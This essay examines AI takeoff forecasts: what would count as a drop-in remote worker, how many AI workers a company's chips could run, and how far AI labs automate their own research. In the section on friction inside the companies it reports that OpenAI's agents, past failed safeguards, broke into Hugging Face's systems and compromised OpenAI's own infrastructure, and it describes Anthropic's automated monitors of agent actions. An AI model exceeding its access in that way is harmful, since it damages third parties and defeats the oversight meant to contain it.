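### What would count as a drop-in worker

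A perfect score on any of these tests wouldn't show that an agent can do a remote worker's job, because in each test a person has already decided what needs doing. Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do his three tasks. If Claude learned to write better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, he says, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He expects his work to keep shifting like this for a handful of years after AI can do large parts of what he does now.

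A convincing test would give an AI a worker's whole job. For example, a company replacing its accountant would give the AI her login and the onboarding that any new hire gets, then leave it to close the books without a list of tasks. The finance director would check its work as often as he checked hers, and the auditor would apply the usual standard. Nobody else at the company would change how they worked. The AI would pass if, at the end, the company were content to leave her post empty.

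The test would also have to cover many months of work. An AI that closed the books correctly twelve months in a row could still have a true success rate as low as 78 percent, since an AI with that rate would manage such a run about one time in twenty. Ruling out rates below 95 percent by the same standard would take 59 correct months in a row. That is almost five years at one company, but sixty companies could each run a copy and have the answer in a month. To reach the 99 percent threshold from the 2023 debate, AI would need similar results in nearly every remote occupation.

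Aschenbrenner's narrower milestone only requires agents to do an AI researcher's job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an early test of this, in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains. The test was demanding because Epoch AI chose a technique that had worked, while many human research projects fail. An agent that regularly passed such tests, on problems it chose itself, would be doing a researcher's job.

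## How many workers a stock of AI chips could run

A company whose accountant leaves has to find another person. If an AI could do her job, its developer could start a second copy the same afternoon and keep starting copies until it ran out of chips. Forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on that number being very large. Nearly every estimate of it comes from one division:

number of workers = output the chips can produce in a day ÷ output one worker needs in a day.

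Analysts can estimate the chips' total computing power to within about a factor of ten, but their estimates of how much one automated worker would need differ by a factor of thousands, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to do a day of human work.

### OpenAI's chips, divided six ways

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI could run with GPT-5 on tasks the model could already do. It put OpenAI's stock of chips at 1.1 million H100-equivalents and assumed that 44 percent, or about 480,000, were running models, while the rest were used for training and experiments. Chips running a language model are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory, so Epoch AI assumed they did only 5 to 30 percent of the arithmetic they could. This gave a total of about 10^25 operations a day.

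Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter (adjustable number) the model uses. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters at a time, which gives 100 to 600 billion operations per token and 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. It also estimated output from usage. ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for customers who reach the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

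As a check, Epoch AI compared this with the 35 trillion tokens a day reported for Google's models. The check is weaker than it looks because Google's total probably counts text the models read as well as text they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats this as very likely and uses a ratio of eight tokens read for every one written. At that ratio, only about 4 trillion of the 35 trillion tokens would be output. Agents make the problem worse because they keep rereading their own earlier work. Such rereading accounts for more than 85 percent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Dividing the total number of tokens processed by the number a worker needs would therefore greatly overstate how many workers the chips could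 run.

To convert tokens into workers, Epoch AI estimated that people think at 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal the daily thinking of 80 million people.

Epoch AI also looked at how many tokens GPT-5 had used on METR's software tasks, to avoid treating a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such tasks would need 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined this with the estimate from thinking speed and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

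An older method divides the chips' computing power by the brain's, estimated at about 10^15 operations a second, instead of counting tokens. A brain running all day would perform 8.6 × 10^19 operations, so OpenAI's chips could match about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 60 times larger. The 116,000 figure also assumes that people work 24 hours a day. With eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers.

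Other forecasters assume different thinking speeds. Aschenbrenner uses 100 tokens a minute, while *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the AI 2027 supplement about chips, uses 10 words a second. The table applies each assumption to the same chips.

| What one worker needs in a day | Tokens | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours of thought at 100 tokens a minute (Aschenbrenner) | 48,000 | 400 million |
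| 8 hours of thought at 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 80 million |
| 8 hours of thought at 10 words a second (Dean) | 384,000 | 50 million |
| 8 hours of METR's tasks, lowest token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| 8 hours of METR's tasks, highest token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| As many operations as a brain performs in 24 hours | – | 116,000 |

These results depend much more on the choice of row in the table than on the estimate of OpenAI's chips. The top row is more than 3,000 times the bottom one. Epoch AI later converted the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and using that figure instead of 1.1 million raises every answer by about half.

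The brain method gives such a low number because it assumes that each worker needs much more computation. A brain that thinks 380 words a minute performs about 120 trillion operations per token, 200 to 1,200 times as many as GPT-5. If Erdil is right that the first AIs able to do all remote work will need at least as much computation as a brain, the low number is the relevant one, and the chips OpenAI had in 2025 could have run far fewer workers than the 2.1 million people at the world's largest employer. If a model about the size of GPT-5 could do the work with better training, the same chips could have run millions of workers.

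Companies' current spending on AI is some evidence against the highest rows. Epoch AI reports that Apple allows some software engineers up to $300 worth of tokens a day, which buys about 5 million tokens of output, and estimates that Meta's staff average about 1 million. If 240,000 tokens were worth a day's labor, an Apple engineer who used the full allowance would have the help of 20 extra workers, and the average Meta employee would have four. Kokotajlo assumes that AI only about doubles the speed of coding at AI companies, which is like adding one worker per coder. If that doubling takes 1 to 5 million tokens a day, OpenAI's 19 trillion would be worth 4 to 19 million workers, well within the range from METR's tasks. The comparison is loose, because people waste some of their tokens and the last million probably helps less than the first.

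### Running copies on the chips that trained the model

Some forecasters start instead with the chips used to train a model. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reasoned that a company could reuse the chips that trained a powerful model to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Davidson had earlier estimated that GPT-4's training chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

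The size of the model makes surprisingly little difference to this method. A bigger model needs more computation per token to run, but it also needs more chips to train, and the two effects cancel. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a company trains a model on *D* tokens in *T* days, the same chips can later generate

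3 × *D* ÷ *T*

tokens a day, provided they run as efficiently as they did in training. With 15 trillion tokens, as Meta used for Llama 3, and 100 days of training, that is 450 billion tokens a day. At 240,000 tokens per workday, the chips could run 1.9 million workers. At the 8 million tokens that GPT-5 needed on METR's harder cases, they could run 56,000.

Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, so the real numbers would be lower. But a company also has chips that were serving customers during the training run, and it could rent more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If only one company had a drop-in worker, it could earn more from a chip than most other users could and outbid them as their contracts ran out. A count based on training chips is therefore more accurate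 for the first few months than for the years after.

Aschenbrenner counted the chips that companies would have for running models, and assumed that a token from a better model would cost no more to generate, since OpenAI had not charged more for GPT-4 than it once had for GPT-3. His 100 million automated researchers, working day and night at 100 tokens a minute, would produce 14.4 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was already producing more than that a day in October 2025. At Aschenbrenner's conversion rate, OpenAI's output was equivalent to that of 130 million people, but it was clearly not getting the work of 130 million researchers.

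He was counting tokens from a future AI as good as a human researcher, so this doesn't refute him. But the number of chips contributes little to his conclusion, since the industry reached the output he described about two years before his date for AGI, with a model that could not do a researcher's job.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

In AI 2027's estimate, Dean expects the leading AI company to be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. He assumes a person thinks at 10 words a second, so each copy would produce 500 words a second. His more detailed table for the same quarter lists 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second, or about 40 percent as much text in total.

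This would use 6 percent of the company's computing power. The company could run many more copies, but Dean expects it to use 35 percent for research experiments, and thinks a larger staff of AIs would leave too little to test their ideas.

The more copies of a model a chip runs at once, the slower each copy runs. To generate one token, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters and a cache, which stores intermediate results from the text so far. Many copies can share one reading of the parameters, but each needs its own cache. Dean illustrates the trade-off with a hypothetical 2027 chip that holds 17.8 terabytes and can read 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, and after a small reserve, the remaining memory can hold the caches of 440 copies. Generating one token for every copy requires reading 16 terabytes of parameters and caches, so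 each copy generates 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens a second.

The company could instead spread one model over ten chips and run only ten copies on it. Together, the chips read 7,200 terabytes a second. They need to read only 5.3 terabytes for every copy to produce one token, so each copy produces about 1,350 tokens a second.

| On 1,000 chips | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
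| Tokens a second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Speed compared with a person | 3 times | 100 times |
| Total tokens a second | 20 million | 1.4 million |

Running each copy 30 times faster reduces total output by more than 90%. An estimate that combined the larger number of copies with the higher speed would be 30 times too big. Dean's forecast correctly uses a compromise between the number of copies and their speed.

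Dean's number of copies also depends on how much text each copy holds in its context. He assumes an average of 20,000 tokens, but Artificial Analysis, which tests models and the hardware they run on, says that coding agents in 2026 routinely hold more than 100,000. At 100,000 tokens, each copy would need five times as much cache, so his hypothetical chip would have room for 88 copies instead of 440. However, developers have found ways to compress the cache. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters, its cache for 20,000 tokens takes about one-fortieth of the space that Dean allows for his much larger model.

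### Counting agents by memory

The H100-equivalent measures how fast chips do arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to how many agents they can run if memory is the limit. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory built into AI chips) shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models.

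This estimate is of agents running at a given moment, whereas Epoch AI's 7 million workers of 2025 work eight-hour days. An agent that never sat idle would work 168 hours a week, compared with about 40 for a full-time employee, so 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million employees. But not all of these chips would be available. Epoch AI notes in its data on memory that companies install chips some time after they are shipped, may never install some, and lose older ones to wear. Companies will also need a large share of the chips for training and experiments.

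Whether the chips could run tens of millions of workers or billions depends on how capable each worker is. Even the best models failed when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work in November, and a developer that wants to run billions of agents today has to use weaker models, which are further from being employable.

The number of workers also depends heavily on how much context each agent needs. Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch estimates how fast the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 percent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate text with Kimi K2.6. The estimate falls from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million as the text the model has to read for each request gets longer. The last two columns convert these rates into numbers of workers.

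| Text read for each 1,000 tokens written | Output tokens a second | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 7.2 billion | 216 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 2.2 billion | 65 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 180 million | 5.4 million |

The same chips running the same model could therefore supply a workforce nearly as large as the human population or one smaller than London's. A drop-in worker belongs towards the bottom of the table because, to close the books, the accountant's replacement would need to hold in context the ledger, the month's messages and any notes it had made on last spring's double bill.

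Memory has improved faster than arithmetic, which favours this kind of agent. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. The comparison is between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), and the 90 percent interval for the 4.6 figure is 4.2 to 5.1. Epoch AI modelled agents that keep 262,000 tokens in the cache and process about 1,000 new ones per request. On that workload, it rates the GB300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, at eight times the older H200.

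The growth will probably slow. Most of it came from replacing one generation of Nvidia chips with another, which multiplied capacity per chip by eight, and Epoch AI expects the next replacement to multiply it by about 2.2. The figures are also theoretical. When Epoch AI compared its predictions with real results for Kimi K3, a newer open model, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

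New workers would also have to compete for these chips with existing AI services. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. If that continues, the price of running an agent could rise even as the number of chips grows.

### From a number of agents to an amount of labor

Each of these estimates gives an agent full credit for whatever it produces. Suppose instead that a person has to check each piece of work and throw away what isn't good enough. If *N* is the number of worker-equivalents, *p* the share of attempts that pass, and *c* the time it takes to check an attempt, as a share of the time a person would need to do the task, then

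labor gained = *N* × (*p* − *c*).

The table applies this to Epoch AI's 7 million workers, assuming that checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it. The 15.8 percent in the top row is Claude Fable 5's success rate on freelance projects in July 2026.

| Share of attempts that pass | Accepted work, in workers | Checkers needed | Labor gained, in workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | 1.1 million | 700,000 | 400,000 |
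| 50% | 3.5 million | 700,000 | 2.8 million |
| 90% | 6.3 million | 700,000 | 5.6 million |
| 99% | 6.9 million | 700,000 | 6.2 million |

At the lowest success rate, the number of workers falls from 7 million to 400,000, and employers need 700,000 people to check the work. If checking took 16 percent as long as doing the work, there would be no gain. The exact numbers mean little because the example combines one model's token use with another model's success rate. But the example explains why programmers can already use so many agents. Automatic tests check much of the agents' work, which brings *c* close to zero, so even a low success rate leaves some benefit.

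Failures also greatly reduce AI's cost advantage. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour-long programming task for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would cost $50 to $100. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, an employer pays for more than six attempts on average per acceptable result, or $6 to $63. If an engineer spends a tenth of an hour checking each attempt, that adds another $32 to $63. The total of $38 to $127 is not clearly less than the engineer's pay for doing the task. At a 90 percent success rate, the total would be $7 to $22.

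Waiting limits the gain from speed just as unautomated work does. If a person spends six hours of an eight-hour job thinking and typing, and two waiting for a colleague to reply or a program to finish, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast does the six hours' work in about seven minutes but still waits two hours. The chips can run other agents in the meantime, so a company could still get most of the output that the 50-fold speed implies if it had about 18 of these jobs under way for each copy. It would have to either keep each paused job's cache in memory or use computing power to rebuild it.

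Agents are also much faster at some kinds of work than others. 01.me's March 2026 blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that all the AI chips in the world could run 6.8 million digital employees. Epoch AI had given almost the same number for OpenAI alone. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports more than 15 million H100-equivalents for the world in January, and OpenAI was using about 3 percent as many to run its models. Most of the disagreement disappears once speed is included. At Epoch AI's rate of about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, the world's chips would have supplied about 220 million workers, while 01.me estimates that its 6.8 million agents could write as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people.

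In the blog post, however, agents have no such advantage at operating ordinary desktop software. The best agent completed 72.7 percent of the tasks on a standard test and people completed 72.4 percent, but agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps to complete the same task. If the accountant's employer uses an old accounting program that works only through menus and mouse clicks, each agent is worth one accountant at best. The same chips could then do the writing of hundreds of millions of people but the bookkeeping of fewer than 7 million.

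More chips do not help with tasks that AI always fails. Running a thousand copies of a model helps if one occasionally succeeds and someone can tell which. For this reason, Epoch AI limited its count to tasks AI could already do, and it pointed out that people can do many tasks that current models can't do with any amount of computing power. Under a stricter standard, where a remote worker must be able to take over a whole job, today's chips can't run any.

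If developers solved the remaining problems all at once, the number of automated workers could go from zero to millions within weeks, because the chips would already be in place. That would be even more abrupt than the jump in revenue that Aschenbrenner predicted. If AI instead learns the accountant's tasks one at a time, there will be no such jump. Agents will use more of the chips with each task they learn, and by the time one can do the whole job, much of the computing power that could have run new automated workers will already be used for parts of human workers' jobs.

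## Whether AI companies can skip adoption by the wider economy

An AI company that could run millions of automated workers could assign some of them to its own research instead of finding outside employers for them all. Before the accountant's firm could hand her job to an AI, it would have to buy the product, give it access to the bank account, satisfy the auditor and decide who answers for mistakes. An AI company already has the model, the chips and the code that automated researchers would work on. It needs no customers or licences to use its own models, and its staff decide what the agents can access. Forecasters with short timelines therefore expect internal deployment, a company's use of its models for its own work, to be well ahead of adoption elsewhere. AI research could become several times faster while most offices still worked as they had before.

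On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that this takes less than 3 years and a 50 percent chance that it takes less than 10. His median wait from the same starting point to AI that clearly outdoes the greatest geniuses is 4 years, so he expects superhuman AI to arrive, in most cases, before human-level AI has finished spreading. If the two waits are independent, his percentages imply that this happens about two times in three.

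He bases his ten-year estimate on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster so far. He also thinks AI could handle much of its own adoption, since an employer could sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the company's systems the next. But he expects this to matter most once AI is superintelligent, so it shortens the wait without changing the order much. His strongest reason for expecting a long wait is regulation, which hardly applies to a company using agents on its own code.

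If Alexander is right, employment and productivity figures would give little warning of a takeoff. An AI company could automate most of its research before AI had replaced many accountants.

### Revenue, chips and data

AI companies can't do without customers altogether, because somebody has to pay for the chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic was doubling its spending on computing power, from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. That was more than half of its revenue in each quarter. OpenAI's president has testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Investors can cover a shortfall, but they do so because they expect sales.

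But the customers don't have to include most of the economy, because a company can apparently pay for one of the world's largest research programmes by automating small parts of other people's jobs. If Anthropic spent half of its $81 billion in annualized revenue on computing power, that would be about $40 billion a year, nearly as much as OpenAI's budget.

Chips are a tighter limit, but they don't seem to be holding AI companies back yet. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and the total is probably still under half with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included. The leading companies can therefore grow faster than the chip industry for a while by outbidding other users. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Their computing power quadruples every year while the world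 total triples, so their share reaches two-fifths after about two and a half years and four-fifths within five.

After that, the two companies could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry's capital spending to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI were already dramatically speeding up the whole economy.

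This puts a rough time limit on the internal-deployment argument. Kokotajlo's date for automating remote work is early 2029, when the leading companies may still be able to take chips from others, while Erdil's is 2045, long after they will have run out of chips to take. Someone who expects automated researchers within four years can believe that the rest of the economy hardly matters, but someone who expects them in twenty has to explain who will pay for the computing power until then. The limit isn't strict, because chips will keep improving and a company can go on doing research with the computing power it has.

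Taking chips from other users also costs money. By May 2026, the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for one data centre and part of another, which is more than it spent on all its computing power in 2025. While a chip runs an agent for Anthropic's own researchers, it can't serve a paying customer.

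Data is the third thing a company might need from outside. If models have to learn from records of professionals at work, as Mechanize's founders expect, an AI company already has such records for AI research, because its own staff do that work. It owns a record of every experiment they run and every correction they make to an agent. It has nothing comparable for accountants, so a shortage of data would delay replacing accountants more than replacing researchers.

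### What the companies report about their own use

Nearly all the figures on internal deployment come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

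Anthropic also describes a research project that agents ran almost from start to finish. It gave them the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the stronger one closed when it learned from the weaker one instead of from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

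The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of the share of research it does, so in September Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which also covers the rest of the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

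| Level | What Claude does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below "collaborates" | Smaller parts of the work, or none | Under 10% |
| "Collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | About two-thirds |
| "Leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| Fully autonomous | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution alone | None |

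In February Claude led less than 1 percent of the work. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolates the index to near-full automation of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A cruder method, a straight line through the two figures, reaches 100 percent in early 2028. But even if Claude led all of the work, a person would still supervise every task. The company would have many more agents but the same number of people to check on them, so the last step, from "leads" to full autonomy, matters more than the rise so far.

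OpenAI made a bolder claim the same month, announcing in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had an automated research intern. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions and need less supervision.

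The agents need a good deal of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes tasks that failed despite the help. Little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Even so, OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for less time than humans worked. The count includes time agents spend on wrong approaches. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

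The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the company's public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Researchers in the top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day. Even if OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who averaged $2,000 a day, their agents would cost about $1 billion a year, which is 2 percent of its planned spending on computing power. OpenAI therefore has little financial reason to wait for customers before giving its agents more work.

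More recently, evaluators at METR studied Anthropic between August and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that. These answers came from informal polls and interviews. METR's own estimate, that progress at Anthropic had doubled, is far lower. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, not by doing research alone.

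Both companies also use AI to grade AI. Claude judged its own success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, and that rate rose by 50 points in six months to 76 percent in May. An automated classifier produced OpenAI's success rates. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work. The Center for AI Safety found that this risk is real when it used an automated judge for freelance work. The error is probably smaller for coding tasks, because code is easier to check than a 3D model, and a steady bias would affect the trend in success rates less than their level.

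### The entry-level, remote-only researcher

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a capability threshold that closely resembled a drop-in remote worker. A model would reach it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. "Entry-level" meant that the AI didn't need a senior scientist's judgment, and "remote-only" meant that it didn't need to do physical work. The hardest requirement was "fully", since an AI that did 90 percent of the job would fall short.

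Anthropic has surveyed its staff to find out whether its models had reached this level. METR's review of the company's February 2026 risk report describes how Anthropic used a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate its entry-level researchers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports a later survey of 18 researchers about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level scientist or engineer, and four more gave it an even chance of becoming one after three months' work on its scaffolding, the tools and instructions that surround a model. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed them further with the respondents.

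Eighteen researchers disagreed about whether the AI could do an entry-level researcher's job. They may have judged the AI's abilities differently or had different jobs in mind. It is also unclear who would count as an entry-level researcher at a company where beginners use agents all day.

METR (2026) concluded in May that the risk report did not adequately support its case. It thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating any of it.

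Anthropic's policy now tests for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, whether or not AI has replaced anyone. Ajeya Cotra read her METR colleagues' November report alongside the policy and thought the company had apparently crossed this threshold already, as thezvi reports. If so, it crossed a line meant to mark the start of a dangerous speedup while Claude was still mainly an assistant and led only about a quarter of the research. The old threshold, a drop-in researcher, could have remained unmet throughout. It was a poor way to detect a speedup in AI research, because AI would meet it only after it could do the last few percent of the job.

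### Friction inside the companies

A company that deploys its own agents avoids the delays of selling them, but it still has to reorganise. At Anthropic, human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company recognised this as a case of Amdahl's law, the formula behind the limit on the accountant's speed. Anthropic responded by having another copy of Claude read every proposed change first. In a test on old code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website. That makes it useful, but it can't replace human reviewers, since it would have missed the other two-thirds.

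Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This change took months and didn't require any outside employer's agreement, whereas a bank might have taken years to make a similar one.

Agents with access to a company's own systems can also do serious damage there. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any moment on its most-used internal platform alone. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic has automated most of the supervision because people could never read all the transcripts,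 so its use of agents can grow only as fast as its trust in its monitors.

In July, OpenAI discovered that such safeguards had failed and that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down the software service it used for training, which it later restored with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In early August, it found preliminary evidence that its newest model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and from 7 August it allowed Astra to run only in more secure research environments.

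Those restrictions held back the best model much more than they held back research. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by another 59 percent, but researchers assigned 17 percent more chips to other models, which made up for 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use dropped by only about 2 percent.

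A forecaster could take the episode as evidence against the usual assumption in models of takeoff that a company puts its best AI to work on research as soon as it exists. For several weeks, OpenAI couldn't fully do that with its best model. From late July to early August, most of the computing power for Astra-class training experiments went to testing safety and security improvements. But a delay of a few weeks is short compared with the ten years that Alexander allows for ordinary adoption. Incidents would slow a takeoff substantially only if they came often, or if companies or governments responded with pauses that covered the weaker models too.

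### What outsiders can check

People outside an AI company can test its public models, read its accounts and estimate how many chips it has. They can learn a fair amount from the public models. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra in early testing and concluded that OpenAI could automate much of its own AI engineering with it. Astra trained models, monitored the runs and often directed 20 to 50 other agents at once. The newsletter estimated that Astra did two days of a junior engineer's work for about $100. These are the impressions of enthusiasts to whom OpenAI had given generous trial access, and they cover engineering, not the choice of what to research.

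Outsiders can't see the models that a company keeps for itself, so public evidence can fall further behind as internal deployment works better. METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and those models accounted for much of the recent speedup. If Anthropic had kept quiet about them, outsiders could reasonably have concluded from its public models that little had changed apart from one jump with Mythos.

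METR spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It also saw internal data on staffing, training compute and unreleased models, which gave it far more information than the public has. Readers of the assessment can see only part of its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

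Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the details means the public has to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most. McCandlish also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to go further and embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams.

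Outsiders could compare AI companies more easily if the companies all counted the same things. Epoch AI has proposed an inventory of the tasks in AI research and development, modelled on the O*NET database. It divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI has used the inventory to classify its agents' tokens, while Anthropic has used Epoch AI's scale of automation to rate its own work. Because a share of tokens isn't a share of work, the two sets of figures still can't be compared.

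Tokens are an especially bad measure of the first phase. A researcher can choose the next month's project in one sentence, and an agent might then write a million tokens of code to carry it out. High-level planning would therefore be a tiny share of the agents' output even if they made most of the decisions. A better measure would be how often researchers follow an agent's choice of experiment and how often that choice turns out to be good. Anthropic has tried a version of the second measurement. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and had Claude judge whether a model would have picked a better next step. Claude judged Mythos Preview's choice better 64 percent of the time in April, up from 51 percent for the best model in November. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had erred, a model could make the better choice in most of them and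 still have worse judgment than the researcher over a whole project.

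## How much automated researchers would speed up AI research

AI could speed up research by choosing better experiments, but Aschenbrenner's argument relies mainly on having vastly more researchers. He expected about 100 million automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress, or 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), in a year or less.

The claim could be true even if each additional researcher contributed very little. If a company employs 1,000 people on research, 100 million automated researchers would be 100,000 times as many, but together they would only have to make progress ten times as fast. Even if each tenfold increase in staff raised the pace by just 58 percent, five such increases would make research about ten times as fast.

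One objection is that thousands of academics already study AI without visibly speeding up the leading companies. Aschenbrenner answered that academics can't work on the newest models, while automated researchers could. He accepted that discoveries get harder to make, but thought they were extremely unlikely to get harder at exactly the rate that automation speeds up the research. His argument about rates is a good reason to expect a surge when automation arrives, but a weaker reason to expect the surge to last. The surge would fade if discoveries got harder faster than the growing workforce could make up for, which would not require a coincidence.

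### The condition for an explosion

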